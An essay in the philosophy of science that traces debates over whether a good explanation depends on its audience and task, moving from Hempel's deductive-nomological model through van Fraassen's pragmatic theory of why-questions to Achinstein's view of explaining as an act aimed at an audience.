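# Correct explanations and good explanations: how usefulness depends on audience and task

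## The distinction, and how Hempel set usefulness aside (1948 to 1965)

An explanation says why something is so, and we can judge it by two standards. A correct explanation is true and accounts for the fact it is meant to explain. A good explanation is worth giving to a particular audience for a particular purpose. An answer often meets both standards, but a correct answer can be useless to the person who asked. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers of science have disagreed about whether a theory of explanation must include the audience. Some hold that it must, because explaining is always explaining to somebody. Others hold that explanation is a relation between facts, or between the sentences that describe them, and that audiences matter only when somebody has to communicate it. Philosophers also disagree about whether a good explanation has to be correct.

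Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, describes a kindergartner who asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him a recent scientific paper on how the number of copies of chromosome 21 a person carries bears on the condition. The paper is correct, but the boy learns nothing from it. Kim uses the case to separate two kinds of theory. On a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation is the correct answer to a question, so the boy's failure to understand doesn't count against it. On a pragmatic theory, an explanation is a good answer for someone to give to a certain audience. "Pragmatic" here is a technical term that means depending on who explains, to whom and in what situation, and has little to do with being practical.

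A correct explanation can also fail people who are able to follow it. A geneticist may follow every line of the same paper and gain nothing, because she has known about the extra chromosome for years. The boy's parents, who are deciding whether to have another child, may follow the paper and find it new, yet be no better able to decide. They need to know how likely the condition is to recur, and the paper covers only what the extra chromosome does. The explanation is then useless for their task, meaning whatever an audience needs an explanation in order to do. The researcher could simplify the explanation for the boy and go deeper for the geneticist. It is less clear that a better version of the same answer exists for the parents, since they may not have been asking the boy's question at all.

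### Laws, conditions and a conclusion

Carl Hempel's theory of explanation is the one that most firmly excludes the audience. Hempel was a logical empiricist, one of a group of philosophers who tried to analyse the concepts of science with formal logic. He and Paul Oppenheim set out the theory in 1948 in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, which opens by placing the question "why?", rather than only "what?", among the foremost concerns of rational inquiry. Hempel published the fullest statement of the theory in 1965.

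Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) treats every scientific explanation as an answer to a why-question of the form "why is it the case that p?", where p is a whole sentence. The fact that p describes is the explanandum, the thing to explain, and whatever someone offers to explain it is the explanans. Requiring a whole sentence makes the question specific, because a request to explain the aurora borealis has no clear meaning until somebody specifies what about it needs explaining, such as why it appears mostly in high northern latitudes or why its displays grow brighter and more frequent when sunspots are at their maximum.

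Hempel also sets aside why-questions that seek reasons to believe a claim. If a forecaster announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and a listener asks why, the listener probably wants grounds for believing the forecast. Someone who asks an explanation-seeking question takes the fact for granted and wants to know what accounts for it. This difference comes up again in the barometer example below.

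The model itself is short. An explanation is an argument whose premises are particular facts, C, and laws of nature, L, and whose conclusion is the explanandum, E:

$$\frac{C_1, C_2, \dots, C_k \qquad L_1, L_2, \dots, L_r}{E}$$

Hempel named it deductive-nomological, "nomological" meaning roughly "having to do with laws". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists its conditions: the conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the premises must be true, and at least one premise must be a law without which the conclusion would no longer follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* happens to illustrate the model with the boy's own subject:

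- Particular fact: this infant's cells contain three copies of chromosome 21.
- Law: every infant with three copies of chromosome 21 in its cells has Down's syndrome.
- Explanandum: this infant has Down's syndrome.

The law in an explanation must be more than a true generalisation. Suppose that all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald. That does not explain why Harry Smith, who sits on the board, is bald, and it gives no reason to think that a new member would lose his hair. A law about gases, by contrast, supports claims about what a gas would do if heated. Hempel tries several ways of stating the difference in general terms, finds fault with each, and admits that the problem has proved very hard to solve.

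For Hempel, such an argument gives understanding by showing that the result was to be expected. For example, when a lump of ice floating in a beaker of water melts, the water level stays the same, even though part of the ice was above the surface. By Archimedes' principle, the floating ice displaces its own weight of water. Melting does not change that weight, so the meltwater exactly fills the space that the submerged part of the ice took up. Anyone who knew these premises beforehand could have predicted the result, and understanding in this sense does not depend on who receives the explanation.

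Hempel extended the idea to laws that hold only with some probability. Salmon recounts the main example in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of these debates. John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and most such infections clear up quickly under penicillin. But some strains resist the drug. If Jones had a resistant strain, the same kind of argument makes a quick recovery improbable, although all the premises of both arguments may be true. According to Salmon, Hempel responded by requiring a statistical explanation to take account of the relevant statistical information in the body of statements accepted at the time. This makes the explanation relative to a state of knowledge, but anyone who accepts the same statements must reach the same verdict, so a kindergartner's confusion still has no bearing on it.

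### "Explains" and "explains to"

Hempel recognizes the kindergartner's problem. Later in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, he grants that to explain something to a person is, broadly, to make that person understand it. In this sense, an explanation is always an explanation to someone. Account A may explain fact X to one person but not to another, who may see nothing in X that calls for explanation, or may find A unintelligible or irrelevant to what was puzzling about X. These cases are close to those of the geneticist, the boy and the parents. But there is also a sense in which A explains X without reference to any person, and Hempel's model is a theory of only that sense.

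Hempel's main argument for setting usefulness aside is a comparison with mathematical proof. Beginners may accept arguments that mathematicians would not count as proofs, and may not understand arguments that mathematicians find illuminating. Psychologists can study what people accept as a proof, and Hempel mentions Jean Piaget's studies of the standards that children of different ages apply. But mathematics also needs a notion of proof that does not depend on the reader. Using such a notion, logicians reached deep results about what can be proved. Hempel argues that science is in the same position. The evidence for a law does not depend on who tests it, and the explanations that scientists base on laws should be objective in the same way.

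The comparison with mathematical proof makes a persuasive case for Hempel's aim, but a weaker case that he had achieved it. Once a mathematical theory is formalized, its rules determine whether a sequence of lines is a proof. The corresponding test for explanations depends on the word "law", which Hempel could not define.

He had a second reason, which is that a satisfied listener proves little. Hempel recalls a newspaper story about a man whose house turned cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood directly under the thermostat, warmed it, and so shut off the heating. That was all the man needed to hear. A listener who knows how thermostats work could supply the missing laws. One who does not know might be just as content, so contentment cannot be the mark of a complete explanation. (It is also true that the man could now move his television. Judged by his task, the one-sentence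 answer lacks nothing, and the laws that would complete it are of no further use to him.)

Hempel makes this point against the physicist Percy Bridgman, who thought that explaining something means reducing it to elements so familiar that we are no longer curious. Familiar things can need explaining. Everyone knows the night sky is dark, but the astronomer Heinrich Olbers derived from a few plausible assumptions, including a static universe, that it should be bright in every direction. The answer Hempel cites, an expanding universe, is much less familiar than the dark sky. An account can also feel familiar without explaining anything. Some people accounted for telepathy by a common subconscious, from which separate minds rise like islands from an underwater continent. This is easy to picture, but it gives no indication of when telepathy should occur and no way to find out that it is wrong.

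Hempel says explicitly that his model does not belittle the importance of audiences. An event such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 has endlessly many aspects, and the context of the inquiry determines which of them a questioner has in view. Background knowledge determines how much a speaker may leave out. Someone explaining why butter melted in a hot pan, for example, doesn't need to mention the melting point of butter. Background knowledge can also determine what the speaker has to include. If a friend's teaspoon melts in a cup of hot punch, the listener is puzzled because they believe that metal does not melt at so low a temperature, and the useful reply is that some alloys do. So for Hempel, the situation can determine which question is being asked and how much of the answer to state, but not whether the answer explains.

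### Arguments that fit the model and seem to explain nothing

Two well-known arguments challenge that last claim. One has the premises that the barometer is falling rapidly and that whenever the barometer falls rapidly, a storm is approaching. It concludes that a storm is approaching. If the second premise is a law, the argument meets every condition of the model. Yet the falling barometer does not explain the storm. Atmospheric conditions cause both, as Salmon points out, and one effect of a common cause does not explain another.

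The second argument concerns John Jones again, now in good health and taking his wife's birth control pills. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. Jones is a man and takes them regularly, so he does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the logic is sound, but the pills are not the reason he does not become pregnant.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel replied that such cases raise purely pragmatic issues. Many explanations that fit the model turn out to be useless, and it is not the job of philosophical analysis to determine which ones have practical value. On this reading, the argument about Jones, like the paper on chromosome 21, is a proper explanation that happens to be useful to nobody.

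Hempel's own pages are less tidy than that. The example of the pills dates from 1971, by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reckoning, so the essay of 1965 could not have answered it. The essay does discuss two relatives of the barometer. One is the pendulum, whose period T depends on its length l and on the acceleration of free fall g:

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{l/g}$$

A pendulum 100 centimetres long has a period of about two seconds, and most people would accept that the length explains the period. The same formula lets one deduce the length from the period, but hardly anyone would say that the pendulum is a metre long because its period is two seconds. Hempel notes this difference but doubts that it is fundamental, since nobody can change either quantity without changing the other. He concludes that common sense offers no clear grounds for deciding which deductions to count as explanations.

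In the other related case, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, known as Koplik spots, appear before the fever of measles and allow a doctor to predict it, but they do not explain it. Hempel suggests that the generalisation from spots to fever may not be a law, because a local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. He leaves open whether every sound prediction is also a potential explanation. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, wrote that, to his knowledge, Hempel by then accepted the barometer and the spots as real counterexamples, and would say that the model gives at best necessary, not sufficient, conditions for an explanation.

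The purely pragmatic reply is therefore one of several defences, and it does not look like a good one. The barometer argument is useful to a sailor deciding whether to leave harbour. It is an excellent answer to the other sort of why-question, which asks for grounds for believing that a storm is coming, but it does not explain why the storm comes. Ten years of studying biology would make the chromosome paper a good explanation for the boy, whereas the explanation that cites Jones's pills looks worse the more a listener knows about reproduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hempel's reply perfectly cogent, but adds that almost everyone who has since tried to improve on the theory has treated the objections as legitimate.

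### Scriven's realm of understanding

Those objections don't challenge Hempel's aim, because one could add a condition about causes, for example, and still have a theory that doesn't refer to an audience. Michael Scriven, an Australian philosopher who trained in England when Ludwig Wittgenstein's influence there was at its height, did challenge the aim, and Salmon traces the disagreement to that background. The logical empiricists studied how symbols relate to one another and to things in the world but left out the people who use them, while the ordinary-language philosophers started from those people.

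Scriven argues, in a passage that both Hempel and Friedman quote, that anyone who asks for an explanation must already understand something. A complete answer therefore connects the puzzling thing to what he calls the "realm of understanding", in a way the questioner can follow. How it does this will differ between physics and history, but he says the "logical function" of explanation is the same in every field. By this standard, the researcher has not yet given the kindergartner a complete answer, because the paper connects his brother's condition to chromosomes and he doesn't know what chromosomes are.

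Hempel replies that "realm of understanding" and "comprehensible" are terms of psychology or pragmatics, not logic. He finds Scriven's remarks quite relevant to those fields, but says they are not about the logic of explanation. He is also impatient with the idea that one theory should cover every use of the word "explanation". Scriven had pointed out that a driver can explain to a mechanic in a Yugoslav garage what is wrong with the car without using language, and Hempel compares this to faulting a definition of mathematical proof because it does not fit 86 proof Scotch.

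The joke is a good answer to the mechanic example, but it is less effective against Scriven's main argument. If Hempel is right about the vocabulary, Scriven has to stop calling the function he described "logical". He could still claim that an answer is incomplete until it connects with something the questioner already understands.

They also argued, more productively, about a smaller case. A man reaching for a dictionary bumps the table with his knee, and the ink bottle tips over and ruins the carpet. As Hempel reports the argument, Scriven thinks that "I knocked over the ink" is a complete and certain explanation which a caveman could have given, and that laws become relevant only if somebody challenges it. Hempel answers that "because" claims more than that one thing happened after another. It implies that knocks of this kind, in circumstances of this kind, generally have such results.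 The caveman's explanation is also less secure than Scriven suggests. If his understanding rests on the assumption that any opaque liquid will stain any cloth, he will wrongly expect mercury to leave a stain.

That seems right about what a speaker commits to by saying "because", but it doesn't mean the owner of the carpet needs to hear any of it. Scriven was describing what makes the answer sufficient for a listener, and Hempel was describing what would have to hold for the answer to be true. Both could be correct, up to a point.

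Friedman argued that the whole exchange rested on a confusion about the word "pragmatic". As Hempel uses it, the word can mean psychological, having to do with people's thoughts and beliefs, or it can mean varying from one individual to the next. Hempel wrongly infers the second from the first. Rational belief is a psychological notion, yet if certain evidence makes a belief rational, it presumably does so for anyone. Understanding could also be psychological without varying between people, in which case a theory of explanation has to deal with it and may still be objective. Friedman also rejected Scriven's view that an explanans must already lie within someone's realm of understanding, because physics often explains things by the behaviour of fundamental particles, which nobody can explain further.

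Friedman's solution helps only in part, because the kindergartner needed something other than an understanding that is the same for everyone. He, the geneticist and his parents differ in what they know and need, and the same correct paper helps none of them. Hempel would say that the researcher had an explanation but failed at the separate task of getting it across. For Scriven, explaining meant getting it across. Hempel and Scriven could agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about whether usefulness to an audience is part of what makes something an explanation or a further merit that an explanation may lack.

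## Van Fraassen: one sentence can ask several questions (1958 to 1993)

In 1958, the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson listed what different people might call the cause of a death in a road accident. The physician says multiple haemorrhage, the barrister says negligence by the driver, the carriage-builder says a defect in the brake blocks, and the civic planner says tall shrubbery where the road turns. All four can be right, but a council deciding whether to cut back the shrubs has little use for the physician's answer.

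Hempel could have accepted all this, since he allowed that context determines which aspect of an event a questioner is asking about. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, drew a stronger conclusion from Hanson's case. He thought philosophers had gone wrong from the start by treating explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, when it is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context. On his view, information is not yet an explanation without a context.

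Van Fraassen argues that too many things lead up to any event for anyone to recite them all, so whoever explains the death has to pick some out. He lists several philosophers' attempts to find an objective rule for picking "the" cause. Lewis White Beck chose the factor we can best control, while Ernest Nagel said the cause is often a factor we cannot control. R. B. Braithwaite chose the unknown factors, and David Bohm chose the most variable ones. Van Fraassen thinks they disagree because the choice depends on the interests of the person asking, as it does in Hanson's example.

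He adds that choosing a cause, unlike choosing a tourist attraction, involves holding some facts fixed. The planner takes the car as it was, bad brakes included, and thinks the accident might not have happened without the shrubbery. The mechanic takes the road as it was and thinks the accident might not have happened with better brakes. Each holds fixed what the other varies, and van Fraassen says that nobody can do both at once. This seems a little strong, since an investigator could make the two comparisons one after the other, and other philosophers read the four answers as parts of one causal story. Still, the planner and the mechanic are comparing the accident with different alternatives.

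Asking for a scientific explanation does not settle which comparison to make. The physician explaining the death of a human organism and the mechanic explaining a car crash can both draw on good science. Van Fraassen even denies that an omniscient being would have the complete explanation. If it had no particular interests, it would never think of a why-question, so it would have no explanations even though it had all the information anyone could need to answer such questions.

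### Why did Adam eat the apple?

A why-question can contain a whole sentence and still be ambiguous. Hempel wanted every why-question to contain one because he thought that would make the question specific, but the meaning of "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on which word the speaker stresses. With the stress on "Adam", the speaker wants to know why Adam ate it and not, say, Eve. With the stress on "apple", the speaker wants to know why he ate that and not some other fruit in the garden. With the stress on "eat", the speaker may want to know why he ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a reasonable answer to the question about eating but not to the one about the apple, since another fruit would also have satisfied his hunger.

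Van Fraassen credits this observation to Bengt Hansson, who circulated it in an unpublished paper in 1974. A question's contrast class is the set of alternatives that the person asking has in mind. People rarely state the contrast class, because everyone in the conversation usually knows what it is.

Contrast classes resolve an old puzzle about paresis, a disease that develops only in people with latent, untreated syphilis, and in only a small proportion of them. A doctor who tells a patient "because you had untreated syphilis" seems to have explained the paresis. But Hempel's theory requires an explanation to give good reason to expect the outcome, and untreated syphilis doesn't, because it rarely leads to paresis. Van Fraassen imagines a mother asking why her eldest son, the mayor of his town, has the disease. Untreated syphilis is a good answer, because she is comparing him with her other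 sons. But if someone asks just after learning that every member of the mayor's country club has a history of untreated syphilis, the comparison is with the other members, and no medical answer is known. Whether the mayor's paresis can be explained therefore depends on whom the questioner is comparing him with.

Van Fraassen concluded that context has to supply the kind of reason the questioner wants, as well as the contrast. Hansson had proposed that an answer is good if it makes the fact more probable than the average alternative. But almost all colds clear up within a week, with or without vitamin C. Given that a patient took vitamin C, recovery is far more probable than its alternative, so "because he took vitamin C" would be a good answer even if the vitamin does nothing. A falling barometer would explain a storm for the same reason.

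### The theory, applied to a porch light

Van Fraassen has a small domestic example of this. A father asks his teenage son, "Why is the porch light on?" On van Fraassen's theory, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and context determines which question the father's words express. The question, Q, has three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

- The topic, $P_k$, is the fact that the questioner asks about. Here it is that the porch light is on.
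- The contrast class, $X$, contains the topic and its alternatives. Here the alternative is that the porch light is off.
- The relevance relation, $R$, is the relation that a reason must bear to the topic and the contrast class. Here the father wants to know what somebody wanted the light on for.

Any of these can change while the words stay the same. If the father stresses "porch", he may be asking why that light is on and the hall light is not. If he and his son are rewiring the house and he didn't expect the light to be on, he may fear that he has caused a short circuit that bypasses the switch. The topic and the contrast class are the same as in the original question, but he now wants an electrical reason rather than one about anyone's wishes.

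A why-question takes three things for granted, which van Fraassen calls its presuppositions. Its topic must be true, every other member of its contrast class must be false, and at least one true proposition must bear the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class. If the father has mistaken the reflection of a street lamp for the porch light, his son should correct him, because there is nothing to explain. If a fault turned the light on, nobody wanted it on, so the son should say that there is no reason of the kind his father has in mind.

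People have to decide whether to accept a question before they know all the facts, so van Fraassen also defines when a question "arises". He writes K for the background theory and information that the people in the conversation accept. A question arises if K implies that the topic is true and its alternatives false, and does not rule out an answer. The father's question can arise even if neither of them knows why the light is on. The question about the mayor and his fellow club members does not arise for anyone whose medical theory implies that nothing distinguishes him from them. Van Fraassen uses this to explain why scientists sometimes refuse a request for explanation without feeling that they have failed. Physicists, for example, do not try to say why a uranium atom decayed at one moment and not another.

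A direct answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". In the son's case, $A$ could be "we are expecting company". Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, lists four conditions that such an answer must meet:

1. $A$ is true: company really is coming.
2. The topic is true: the light is on.
3. No other member of the contrast class is true: the light is not off.
4. $A$ bears the relevance relation to the topic and the contrast class: the visit is the sort of thing for which somebody would want the light on.

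Van Fraassen's own definition is slightly looser. Anyone who gives a direct answer asserts that the first three conditions hold, but an answer needs only relevance to count as direct. If the son has the wrong evening, "because we are expecting company" is still a direct answer, though a false one. Hempel thought that the word "because" implies a general law, but for van Fraassen it signals only that $A$ is the kind of reason the question calls for.

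### Ranking the answers

A question may have several direct answers, and van Fraassen gives three criteria for ranking them. One is how probable $A$ is, given K. The son's answer does well on this criterion if there is a note on the fridge about dinner guests.

Another criterion is how strongly $A$ favours the topic over its alternatives. The father already knows that the light is on, so no answer can make it more probable to him. Van Fraassen therefore uses only K(Q), a part of the background that leaves out the topic and whatever implies it. Suppose that, given only K(Q), the porch light is on one evening in five, but nineteen in twenty when the family expects company. The odds in favour of "on" are then 1 to 4 without the son's answer and 19 to 1 with it, so the answer favours the topic strongly. Van Fraassen admits that he has no rule for deciding what belongs in K(Q), and says that the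 other theories he discusses have the same problem.

With more alternatives, an answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Van Fraassen gives a schematic case with a thousand possible outcomes. At first, ten of them, including the topic, have a probability of 9.9 per cent each. Given the answer, the topic has a probability of 9 per cent and every other outcome has about 0.1 per cent. The topic is then slightly less probable than before, but roughly a hundred times as probable as any alternative.

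The remaining criterion is how the answer compares with other answers to the same question. Another answer might be more probable, favour the topic more, or make the first one irrelevant. Suppose the son had said "because it's Saturday", and Saturdays matter only because guests tend to come then. Once the father knows that guests are coming, he learns nothing more about the light from the day of the week. In technical terms, the guests "screen off" the day.

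Van Fraassen's own example of this is a university that admits a smaller proportion of women than of men and turns down Janet. "Because she is a woman" seems to partly explain the rejection. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to the departments that admit fewer people. If Janet applied to history, that fact screens off her sex, and it is the better answer. It is also much more useful to somebody who wants to change the admission figures, although usefulness is not part of the criterion.

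Van Fraassen offers no formula for combining these criteria and doubts that one would be worth having. He also says he is less confident in the criteria than in the rest of the theory.

### True, but an answer to something else

In van Fraassen's version of the porch-light story, the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb through it. The reply is true and states what makes the light shine, but most people would think the boy was being impudent.

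Van Fraassen's theory accounts for this. The son's reply is a direct answer to the question his father would have been asking if they had been rewiring the house, and it would have been welcome then because it would show that there was no short circuit around the switch. It doesn't answer the question his father was asking, because it leaves out what anyone wanted. In Hanson's example, the explanation that cites the haemorrhage is useless to the council for the same reason. A correct explanation can therefore be useless to an audience because it explains something they did not ask about. This improves on Hempel's treatment, in which the son has explained the light but been unhelpful, whereas on van Fraassen's theory he hasn't yet given his father an explanation.

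The theory does less well with the family from Kim's example, whose kindergartner asked why his brother has Down's syndrome and received a scientific paper about chromosome 21. The parents are the easiest case, because they wanted to know how likely the condition is to recur and the paper answered a different question. (Van Fraassen's theory covers only why-questions, though, and "how likely is it?" is not strictly one.) The boy, however, may well have received an answer to the question he asked. The extra chromosome is relevant, the claim about it is true, and it strongly favours the topic, so the answer does well on all three criteria even though he can't follow it.

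The geneticist has known about the extra chromosome for years. K contains whatever the people in the conversation already accept, and an answer scores well on the first criterion if K makes it probable. An answer she already knows has a probability of one, so an explanation that tells her nothing new gets the highest possible score. A suitable choice of K(Q) might fix this problem, but there is no rule for choosing it.

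One could try to handle the boy's case by building his needs into the relevance relation. Van Fraassen allows these relations to be demanding, as when a detective wants a motive strong enough to account for murder. A child could likewise want a reason that mentions only things he has heard of, which would rule out chromosomes and let in some simpler truth. But this would not help if the problem were the wording. For van Fraassen, questions and answers are abstract, and different sentences can express the same answer. A clear sentence and an impenetrable one may therefore express the same explanation, though only the clear one is useful to a five-year-old.

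Peter Achinstein, who thinks of explaining as an act aimed at an audience, denies for related reasons that van Fraassen's theory is pragmatic at all. Hardcastle, in *A Problem-Solving Account of Scientific Explanation*, draws on van Fraassen but makes understanding part of the theory of explanation. On this account, to explain is to solve what psychologists call an insight problem, and understanding results from solving it.

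### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen also uses the relevance relation to account for the direction of explanation. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow. One can equally well calculate the height from the shadow, but "because its shadow is 75 feet long" does not seem to explain why a pole is 100 feet high. Hempel had met the same problem with the pendulum and doubted the difference between the two directions was fundamental. Van Fraassen thinks the difference is real but comes from context. If so, some change of context should reverse the direction, and he wrote a short story to show how.

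The narrator is staying with an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, who takes tea on his terrace at five. As a tower's shadow moves towards them, the narrator asks why it has to be so long. He means this as a complaint, but the Chevalier takes it as a question. The Chevalier says he had the tower built in 1930 on the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette on her first visit to the house. She would have been 175 that year, so he made the tower 175 feet high. Given that height, the course of the sun and the laws of trigonometry, he explains, the shadow could not be any shorter.

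That night a maid tells the narrator a different story, then fades through the wall. She says the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had been madly in love with. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, which is why the tower had to be so high.

In the Chevalier's account, the height explains the shadow, while in the maid's, the shadow seems to explain the height. Van Fraassen means the story to show that the direction of explanation depends on which kind of reason is relevant in the context, and that the facts about light and towers don't fix it.

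Salmon replied that the Chevalier's earlier desire for a shadow of that length explains the height, and he denied that effects explain their causes, even where people act on purpose. This reply seems right. If trees had blocked the evening sun from the tower ever since it was finished, no shadow would ever have reached the terrace, and the vow would explain the height just as well. Van Fraassen nearly concedes the point when he introduces the story, saying that the relevant factor will be a person's desires, which he counts as another kind of cause.

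The original puzzle was also about a calculation that uses only the shadow, the sun and the laws of optics, with no mention of a vow. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) defends van Fraassen on most points but grants that he did not solve the problem in that form. The story shows that "so that its shadow would reach the terrace" can be exactly what a guest needs to hear, but not that a shadow explains a tower's height whenever someone is interested in it.

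### Kennedy's stars

In van Fraassen's formal theory, context determines the relevance relation, but the theory sets no limit on which relation that can be. Salmon had studied van Fraassen's book with some care for five years before he noticed this in a discussion with the philosopher Philip Kitcher. The two published their objection in 1987.

In logic, a relation is simply a set of ordered pairs. Take any truth $A$, for example that Julius Caesar died on the Ides of March. Now define a relation that holds between this truth and the father's topic and contrast class, and between nothing else:

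$$R = \{\langle A, \langle P_k, X \rangle\rangle\}$$

Caesar's death now bears $R$ to the porch light's being on rather than off. "Because Caesar died on the Ides of March" is therefore a direct answer, by the formal definition, to the question that contains $R$, and the same construction works for any two truths.

Kitcher and Salmon also gave an example of a question that people might really ask: "Why did John F. Kennedy die on 22 November 1963?" The contrast class has one member for his dying on each day of that year and one for his surviving the year. The relevance relation is astral influence, and the answer accurately describes the positions of the sun, moon, planets and stars when he was born.

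Salmon tests this answer against van Fraassen's three criteria. It is practically certain, because astronomical records are excellent. It strongly favours the topic, because an astrologer who already knows the date can surely find a way to derive it. No other answer is more probable or favours the topic more, and nothing the astrologer believes makes the stars irrelevant. The explanation therefore fully meets all three criteria. Van Fraassen's probabilities are most naturally read as personal degrees of belief, and learning about the stars would change what a sincere believer in astrology expects.

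Kitcher and Salmon think this leaves van Fraassen with two unwelcome options. If he puts no limit on relevance, anything can count as an explanation. If he does limit it, he has to admit that a theory can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observable facts, which he denies. In his view, accepting a scientific theory means believing only that it is right about what people can observe, and explanatory power depends on how people use the theory.

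They found no fault with van Fraassen's account of why scientists refuse some questions, and Salmon called his treatment of the pragmatics of explanation the best so far. But they objected that describing how context affects explanation is not enough to establish what explanation is.

### Lloyd and Anderson's defence

Following Alan Richardson, Lloyd and Anderson (1993) reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that van Fraassen had always restricted which factors can count as relevant. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that the context, including the questioner's interests, only determines which of the scientifically relevant factors matter. Astrology is not accepted science, so the right response to the question about Kennedy's stars is to reject it rather than work out how many marks an answer would get.

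Van Fraassen did write the passage, and it plainly expresses what he wanted, but he did not keep to it. When he introduces the relevance relation, he imagines someone asking why an electrical conductor warped during a short circuit. He says that if the person wants the events that led up to the warping, then human error, moisture in the switches, or even spells cast by witches can count as relevant, because evaluation comes later. Evaluation would probably be enough to reject the witches, since K presumably implies that nobody cast a spell. It is not enough in Kennedy's case, because the statement about the stars is true. Lloyd and Anderson's limit is therefore better seen as a repair to the theory than as a correct reading of it. The repair is easy to make and rules out both the astrologer and Caesar examples.

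They are less clear about how the limit works. At first they say that van Fraassen would reject the astrological question because astrology is not an accepted theory. Later they discuss Bill, Jane and Dick, who are looking at a study in which one subject out of a group developed lung cancer. Bill asks why it was that subject, and wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Jane accepts a biomedical theory on which smoking matters, and answers that the subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking is irrelevant. If his only ground is what his tarot reader told him, he isn't entitled to reject the question, and can at most say that he doesn't know the answer. To reject it, he needs a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant. By that stricter standard, van Fraassen could reject the astrological question only if science rules astrology out, and not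 just because astrology is missing from accepted science.

The repair also leaves scientists to decide what is relevant. Hempel's critics wanted to know what makes atmospheric pressure, and not the barometer, relevant to a storm. Deferring to accepted science doesn't explain what scientists are tracking when they call something relevant. It is also unclear how the limit applies to everyday explanations, which van Fraassen meant his theory to cover. No scientific theory lists expected guests among the reasons for leaving a porch light on. Common knowledge about people would have to determine what is relevant in such cases, and among astrologers that might include beliefs about the influence of the stars.

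Cani accepts this consequence and sees no difficulty in admitting astral influence in a context where people accept astrology. Lloyd and Anderson argue more carefully that even someone who believes in objective relevance can find out what is relevant only by consulting the best available theories. Such a person will accept and refuse the same questions as van Fraassen, and give and rank the same answers, so a standard of correctness beyond accepted theory would make no difference to anyone's practice. Lloyd and Anderson allow that realists, who think science aims to describe how things really are, may still want that standard, but say the dispute is then about objectivity rather than explanation.

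This is convincing as an account of how people should behave when they explain things. Kitcher and Salmon refused the astrological question by appealing to twentieth-century science, and it is hard to see what else they could have appealed to. But the account does not remove the difference between an explanation that people are entitled to accept and a correct one. Suppose Dick has a respectable theory on which smoking is irrelevant. He is then as justified in rejecting Bill's question as Jane is in answering it, but someone who wants to avoid lung cancer still needs Jane's answer.

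## Achinstein: explaining as an act aimed at an audience (1971 to 2010)

Van Fraassen's theory has no place for what a listener can follow or already knows, because he takes an explanation to be an abstract answer to an abstract question. Peter Achinstein, a philosopher of science at Johns Hopkins University, started with the person who does the explaining. By 1971 he was defining explanation as conveying understanding, and in 1983 he published his full theory in *The Nature of Explanation*, which treats an explanation as the product of an act of explaining. He doesn't seriously discuss scientific explanation until almost a third of the way through the book. Salmon warns impatient readers not to start there, because the later chapters rely on all the earlier ones.

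Achinstein treats explaining as what the philosopher J. L. Austin called an illocutionary act, something a person does in saying something, such as promising or warning. The words alone don't determine which act the speaker performs. If John feels ill this morning, a physician can explain why by saying "He drank too much last night." If John's wife uses the same sentence to criticise him, she hasn't explained anything, although what she said is true and names the cause.

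### What the speaker intends and believes

Achinstein writes Q for a question, such as "Why did Nero fiddle?", and q for the same question in indirect form, "why Nero fiddled". Between them, Salmon and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy report three conditions that a speaker S has to meet in order to explain q by uttering some words u:

1. S utters u with the intention of making q understandable.
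2. S believes that u expresses a correct answer to Q.
3. S intends the audience to understand q by coming to know, of the answer that u expresses, that it is correct.

Douven (2011) points out in *Peter Achinstein*, a review of Achinstein's collected essays, that enlightening somebody by accident is not enough to count as explaining. An electrician who mutters "the fuse has blown" to herself explains nothing to the householder who overhears her, even if he now understands why his lights are out.

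The speaker must also intend the audience to learn from the answer itself. Nickel (2010), in *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have to Be?*, imagines someone asking why the tides are always high on opposite sides of the Earth and being told "Newton is really important here." The reply may remind the questioner of gravity, but it is a hint, not an explanation. Nickel uses the case to show what counts as a direct answer. Achinstein's conditions also exclude the reply, because the speaker hopes she will think of a different sentence from the one he said.

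The requirement that explainers believe their answers causes more trouble. Gaszczyk, in *Helping others to understand*, describes Stella, a creationist who teaches a university seminar on evolution. She is an expert on the theory and thinks it is false, but she teaches it because she thinks a teacher ought to present the most accurate science. She teaches it well, and her students come to understand evolution. Yet by Achinstein's conditions she has not explained it to them, because she doesn't believe her answers are correct. Gaszczyk credits her with intending to produce understanding. Even that is doubtful on Achinstein's strict definition, since she can hardly intend her students to *know* that an answer is correct when she thinks it is wrong. One could reply that she explains only what the theory claims, and that she believes her answers about that, but Gaszczyk finds this unsatisfactory.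 The result is awkward because her students would hear the same lectures from a teacher who believed the theory.

None of the conditions requires the speaker to succeed. One objection, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an act of speech can produce beliefs that aren't knowledge, and Achinstein does not distinguish the acts that are likely to produce knowledge from those that aren't. The best reply is that explaining doesn't have to guarantee knowledge. A teacher can explain long division to a class that learns nothing, just as a lifeguard can warn swimmers who ignore her.

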